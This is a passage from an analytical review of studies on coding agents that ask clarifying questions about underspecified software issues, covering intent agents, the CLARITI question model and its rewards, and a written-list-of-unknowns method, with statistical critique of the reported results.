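| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened issue, nobody to ask | 54.8% | |
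| Shortened issue, single agent | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Shortened issue, separate intent agent | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With the intent agent, Sonnet 4.5 recovered 94% of the performance it had lost to the missing details, compared with 41% with the single agent. A comment on the paper's Hugging Face page gives the rate with the complete issue as 70.8% instead of 70.4%, which would lower the 94% to 91%. With either figure, the intent agent's result is within seven issues of the result with complete issues, a difference too small to distinguish the two.

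The gain over the single agent is much firmer. The percentages correspond to 306 of 500 issues solved by the single agent and 347 solved with the intent agent. This difference of 41 would be significant at the 5% level even if the two set-ups had as few solved issues in common as those totals allow.

The missing details lowered Sonnet 4.5's solve rate less than they did the older models'. When it couldn't ask questions, Sonnet 4.5 solved 78% as many issues as it did with the complete text, whereas Claude Sonnet 3.5 in *Ambig-SWE* solved about half as many. The newer model may be better at finding details in the code, or it may have memorized more of the fixes. The two studies may also have shortened the issues differently.

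### Whether the agent asked about the right issues

Edwards and Schuster say their system saves its questions for the more complex issues. Sonnet 4.5 asked questions on 68.8% of the issues, with an average of 3.06 on each. It solved 76.9% of the issues it didn't ask about, while the version with nobody to ask solved 77.6%, presumably of the same issues.

| | Issues | Solved with nobody to ask | Solved with the intent agent |
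|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asked | 344 | 153 (44%) | 227 (66%) |
| The agent did not ask | 156 | 121 (78%) | 120 (77%) |

The whole gain of 73 issues comes from the group where the intent agent asked questions. The agent made no difference where it asked nothing, so it is unlikely to help simply by giving the work a second look.

*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* treats the near-equal results in the bottom row as proof that the agent knew when a question was unnecessary. But an agent that asks nothing has the same information as an agent with nobody to ask, so it should solve about as many issues even if it should have asked. The better evidence is in the middle column, where the agent without a user did far worse on the issues that the intent agent chose to ask about. Those issues may also have been harder to program, not just harder to understand. Results with the complete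 text for both groups of issues would show how much the missing details mattered in each.

By *Ambig-SWE*'s scoring, this agent has a miss rate of 31%, because every issue was shortened and so every silence counts as a miss. But the agent can hardly have lost much by staying silent, since it came close to the rate with the complete text. A miss rate that counts every silence equally can therefore make a good detector look mediocre. The figures don't include a false alarm rate.

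With the intent agent, Kimi K2.6 solved the same number of issues as Sonnet 4.5, but it asked questions on 87% of all issues (all but 65), with an average of 8.71 questions. In total, it asked the user at least three and a half times as many questions as Sonnet. The abstract of the revised version attributes "well-calibrated information-seeking behavior" to the system in general, but that description fits Sonnet better than Kimi.

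### Whether detection alone made the difference

The timing of the questions changed along with their number. An interactive baseline, presumably an agent told to question the user first, asked 97.6% of its questions early in the work. Sonnet 4.5 with the intent agent asked 41.8% of its questions early and 43.4% in the middle. The single agent asked 43.9% of its questions late, when it had probably already written much of its patch. Gulati and colleagues found that agents repairing software generally benefited less from missing details when they received them late, so detecting the gaps earlier could explain part of the gain.

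The questions may also have improved. An intent agent that has just worked out what is missing can name the gap precisely, while an agent in the middle of an edit may ask something vaguer. The experiment therefore shows that a separate detector improves noticing and asking combined, but it doesn't isolate the effect of noticing. An experiment could do so by having the intent agent signal only that a question is needed and the main agent write every question.

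Fang and colleagues tested the method independently on ClarifyCodeBench and found a smaller benefit. Compared with a prompt that merely allows questions, the method uncovered slightly more of the gaps, but its precision, the share of questions that were on target, was lower. With GPT-5.5, precision fell from 59% to 34%. F1 rose by six points for Grok 4.5 and by less than 1.5 points for each of the other three models.

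On these self-contained problems, the intent agent has no repository to read about and no long record of exploration, so it has to judge the text of the problem, much as the main agent does. Fang and colleagues also scored the questions rather than the programs. Their result suggests that adding a second agent won't reliably make a model better at detecting gaps, though it doesn't contradict the gain on repository issues.

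### Training a model to ask answerable questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues changed only the questions. Their small model, CLARITI, reads the shortened issue and writes all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. The simulated user answers them, and the coding agent receives the answers along with the issue. The coding agent is always Seed OSS 36B, an open model from ByteDance, limited to 30 steps.

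CLARITI started as Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on 3,000 examples, each pairing a shortened issue with suitable questions. DeepSeek-V3 made these examples from issues in projects outside SWE-bench Verified. It removed information from each issue, listed what was missing and turned each gap into a question. The researchers discarded any question that mentioned a name found only in the complete issue, because a model that had read only the shortened version would have had to make up that name.

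After this supervised training, the model still asked for information already in the issue and reused the same generic questions. The researchers corrected this with reinforcement learning on 1,000 more issues. For each issue, the model wrote eight sets of questions, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, scored them. The training then made the smaller model more likely to write sets like those that scored above the average of the eight.

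The most direct score would have been whether the coding agent then solved the issue, but that meant running the agent in full for every set of questions. The researchers used four cheaper scores in its place:

1. **Non-redundancy** = 1 − (questions the shortened issue already answers / all questions)
2. **Diversity** = 1 − (questions similar to others / all questions)
3. **Answerability** = questions the complete issue answers / all questions
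4. **Relevance** = the average weight of the questions' categories, with the highest weight for error information

The total reward is the average of the four scores. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity gets zero on every score after that one. Without the non-redundancy filter, the model could earn the answerability reward by asking about what it had just read, because the complete issue normally answers any question that the shortened issue answers. For diversity, the judge compares the questions with one another and with sets the model wrote recently, which penalises a model that asks every user the same safe question about software versions.

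The paper gives two different lists of category weights. The table shows both, along with the share of each model's questions in each category.

| Category | Weight, main text | Weight, appendix | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | CLARITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 1.00 | 6.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 0.60 | 29.9% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 0.59 | 11.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
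| Reproduction steps | 0.143 | 0.42 | 24.7% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 0.58 | 24.1% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 0.23 | 3.4% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The main-text weights are proportional to the published Shapley values, but they can't have produced the reported relevance scores. CLARITI's reported score is 0.622, and its mix of questions scores 0.625 with the appendix weights but 0.188 with the main-text weights. If CLARITI was also trained with the appendix weights, a question about expected behaviour counted 58% as much as one about the error, although its Shapley value is 31% as large. CLARITI would then test a somewhat different ranking from the one the paper derives.

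CLARITI's three answerable questions about the Sphinx issue concerned the error, how to reproduce it and the software versions. If the judge found no two of them similar, they score 1 on each of the first three rewards. The fourth reward, relevance, is the average of the appendix weights for the three topics, (1.00 + 0.42 + 0.59) / 3 = 0.67. The total reward is then (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.92.

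A single answerable question about the error would have earned the full 1.00. All four scores are averages or shares, so none of them rewards the model for covering a second gap. Even so, CLARITI went from asking 1.5 questions per issue after supervised training to 3.0 after reinforcement learning. Longer training on the same rewards might reduce that number.

### Better questions, same coding agent

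The researchers tested the questions on 250 shortened issues. The last two columns of the table show estimates of how many answerable questions each model asked per issue and how many redundant or unanswerable ones, based on multiplying its answerability score by its number of questions.

| Who wrote the questions | Issues solved | Questions | Answerability | Relevance | Answerable | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
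| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | | | | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 0.339 | 0.576 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 0.369 | 0.580 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 | 0.622 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Nobody, with the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 | | | | |

This experiment isolates its stage better than the intent agent experiment does. The coding model, scaffold, issues and simulated user all stay the same, and the coding agent never decides whether to ask, so the difference between 22.4% and 36.8% comes from the questions and their answers. This is good evidence that better questions lead to more working patches, at least for an agent that gets the answers before it starts.

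This result is much weaker evidence that CLARITI asks better questions than GPT-5. The difference between 36.8% and 35.6% is only three issues out of 250, 92 against 89. If the two versions had different outcomes on about 40 issues, the true difference could be from about 4 percentage points in GPT-5's favour to 6 in CLARITI's. The researchers say only that CLARITI matches GPT-5, which is fair, though a sample this small can't rule out a modest gap either way.

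The reduction in questions is clearer. CLARITI got a similar result with 41% fewer questions. The paper describes this as "roughly half the user interactions", but every model sent its questions in one batch, so the user had a single round in each case. Fewer questions would give the user less to read and answer, provided each one asks for about as much.

CLARITI seems to have made up for its shorter lists of questions by asking more often about the error. It averaged about 0.8 such questions per issue, compared with 0.5 for GPT-5 and 0.3 for GPT-5 nano. On one matplotlib issue it asked nothing, while all of GPT-5 nano's questions were redundant and all of GPT-5's were unanswerable. The researchers suggest that this restraint is a by-product of the rewards, which penalise bad questions.

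CLARITI is weak when a gap is visible only to someone who understands the code. The researchers found GPT-5 better at tracing the symptoms in an issue to the part of the program behind them. A larger model could have the same trouble if it reads only the issue, so a natural next test would be to have CLARITI write its questions after the agent has explored the project.

### What happens without each reward

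To find out which rewards mattered, the researchers trained versions of the model without the answerability reward or without the relevance reward, and tested the model from before reinforcement learning.

| Version | Issues solved | Questions | Answerability | Relevance | Answerable | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 0.382 | 0.583 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 0.341 | 0.613 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
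| Without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 0.390 | 0.596 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| All four rewards | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 | 0.622 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Without the answerability reward, the agent scored 24.4%, slightly above the 22.4% it scored with no questions at all. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions "actively degrade performance" by cluttering the material the agent works from. But the agent did no worse with these questions than without any, so they may have been useless rather than harmful.

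The clutter explanation also fits badly with the other models' results. The version trained without the answerability reward asked about 1.6 redundant or unanswerable questions per issue. CLARITI asked 1.9 and GPT-5 asked 3.2, yet both led to far more working patches. GPT-5 nano had almost the same answerability score as the version trained without the reward and asked twice as many such questions, but the coding agent still solved 29.6% of the issues with its help. A direct test would delete the unanswerable questions and their replies from finished conversations and run the coding agent again. If clutter is the problem, the agent should solve more issues.

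Answerability alone doesn't predict success either. The model with only supervised training scored 0.382 on answerability, above the finished CLARITI's 0.373, but its questions barely helped the agent. It asked so few that it got about half as many answers as CLARITI. The number of answerable questions doesn't fully explain success, because the version without the answerability reward and the version without the relevance reward both asked about 0.9 per issue, yet their success rates differed by almost eight points.

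Perhaps a question has to be both answerable and relevant to help. The two scores are separate averages, so they don't measure how often the same question is both. A model could get a good relevance score from unanswerable questions about errors and a good answerability score from irrelevant questions about version numbers. Counting the answerable questions in each category would show whether CLARITI is better at asking questions that are both.

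Some of the differences between versions may also be due to chance, because each version appears to come from a single training run, and reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different models from the same training setup. The supervised model's score of 24.2% doesn't fit the experiment as described, because 24.2% of 250 issues is 60.5. It would fit 121 out of 500, so the researchers may have tested that model on a different set.

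They report no versions without the non-redundancy or diversity rewards, although they describe what each one prevents. Fang and colleagues provide some indirect support for the non-redundancy reward. Their method, CONTRA, also discards questions that the text already answers. Removing that check for GPT-5-mini lowered precision from 36.2% to 26.5%, while removing the relevance check lowered it only to 31.3%. So models propose many redundant questions unless something filters them out, although this experiment didn't measure the effect on the finished programs.

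### Keeping a written list of unknowns

King and Flanigan tried to improve the whole conversation. Their agent first decides what type of issue it has and lists the details it needs. For a bug, these might include the actual behaviour, the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce it. The agent marks missing details as UNKNOWN and asks the user about them until it knows enough to begin. It updates the list as it explores the code, makes changes and checks them. King and Flanigan do this with instructions alone, without any training.

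They compared it with plain OpenHands and with an agent modelled on the one in *Ambig-SWE*, which is instructed to ask the user questions. All three agents had the same tools and a limit of 100 steps.

| Model | Plain OpenHands | Instructed to ask | Written list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
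| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| Average | 32.9% | 44.1% | 46.9% |

On average, the list raised the resolve rate by 14 points over plain OpenHands, but an ordinary instruction to ask raised it by 11. The list itself therefore added less than three points, and its effect varied a lot between models. If about one issue in five came out differently between two set-ups, each comparison would have a margin of error of roughly four points. GPT-5's gain of 3.4 points and Devstral's loss of 3.6 could then both be chance, but Qwen's gain of almost seven points would be hard to explain by chance.

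King and Flanigan also counted how many of each agent's messages asked for information rather than summarising changes or offering more help. For every model, the set-up that asked for information most often also solved the most issues. This holds for Devstral too, whose instructed agent asked more than the one with the list. The simplest explanation is that the list works by getting models to ask more, but didn't for Devstral. The list may also help an agent organise its programming, which could be tested by giving the agent the list with no user to answer.

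Despite the extra conversation, GPT-5 took 38 steps per issue with the list, down from 53 in plain OpenHands, and the cost fell from $1.13 to $0.86, not counting the user's time. GPT-5-mini went from 49 steps to 39. In *Ambig-SWE*, however, Qwen 3 Coder took as many steps with a user as without one, and Claude Sonnet 4 took more. King and Flanigan's tasks begin with a single vague sentence, so an agent that doesn't ask questions probably wastes more steps looking for the problem.

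This intervention changes several stages at once, because the list affects whether the agent asks, what it asks, when it stops and how it plans the patch. The results are useful to someone who wants a better agent, but they can't show which of these changes helped.

### Why GPT-5-mini keeps up with GPT-5

With the written list, GPT-5-mini solved 58.8% of the issues at $0.24 each, and GPT-5 solved 58.0% at $0.86. When King and Flanigan sorted the issues by difficulty, they found that GPT-5 did best on the harder programming problems but fell behind on simpler ones. They attribute some of those failures to the conversation, in which GPT-5 asked unnecessary questions or didn't return to a detail the user had left out. A language model also rated GPT-5-mini's conversations as more natural and coherent.

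In their example, GPT-5's patch ignored improper inputs. This was at least partly a failure of conversation, because GPT-5 had asked the right question but did not pursue it when the user didn't answer.

Removing the user lowered GPT-5-mini's score by twice as many percentage points as GPT-5's, which also suggests that the smaller model gained more from talking to the user. But that comparison covered only 50 issues, and the simulated user could skip questions in a long list, which put GPT-5 at a disadvantage because it often sent many at once. If a more patient user had answered them all, GPT-5 might have gained more than GPT-5-mini.
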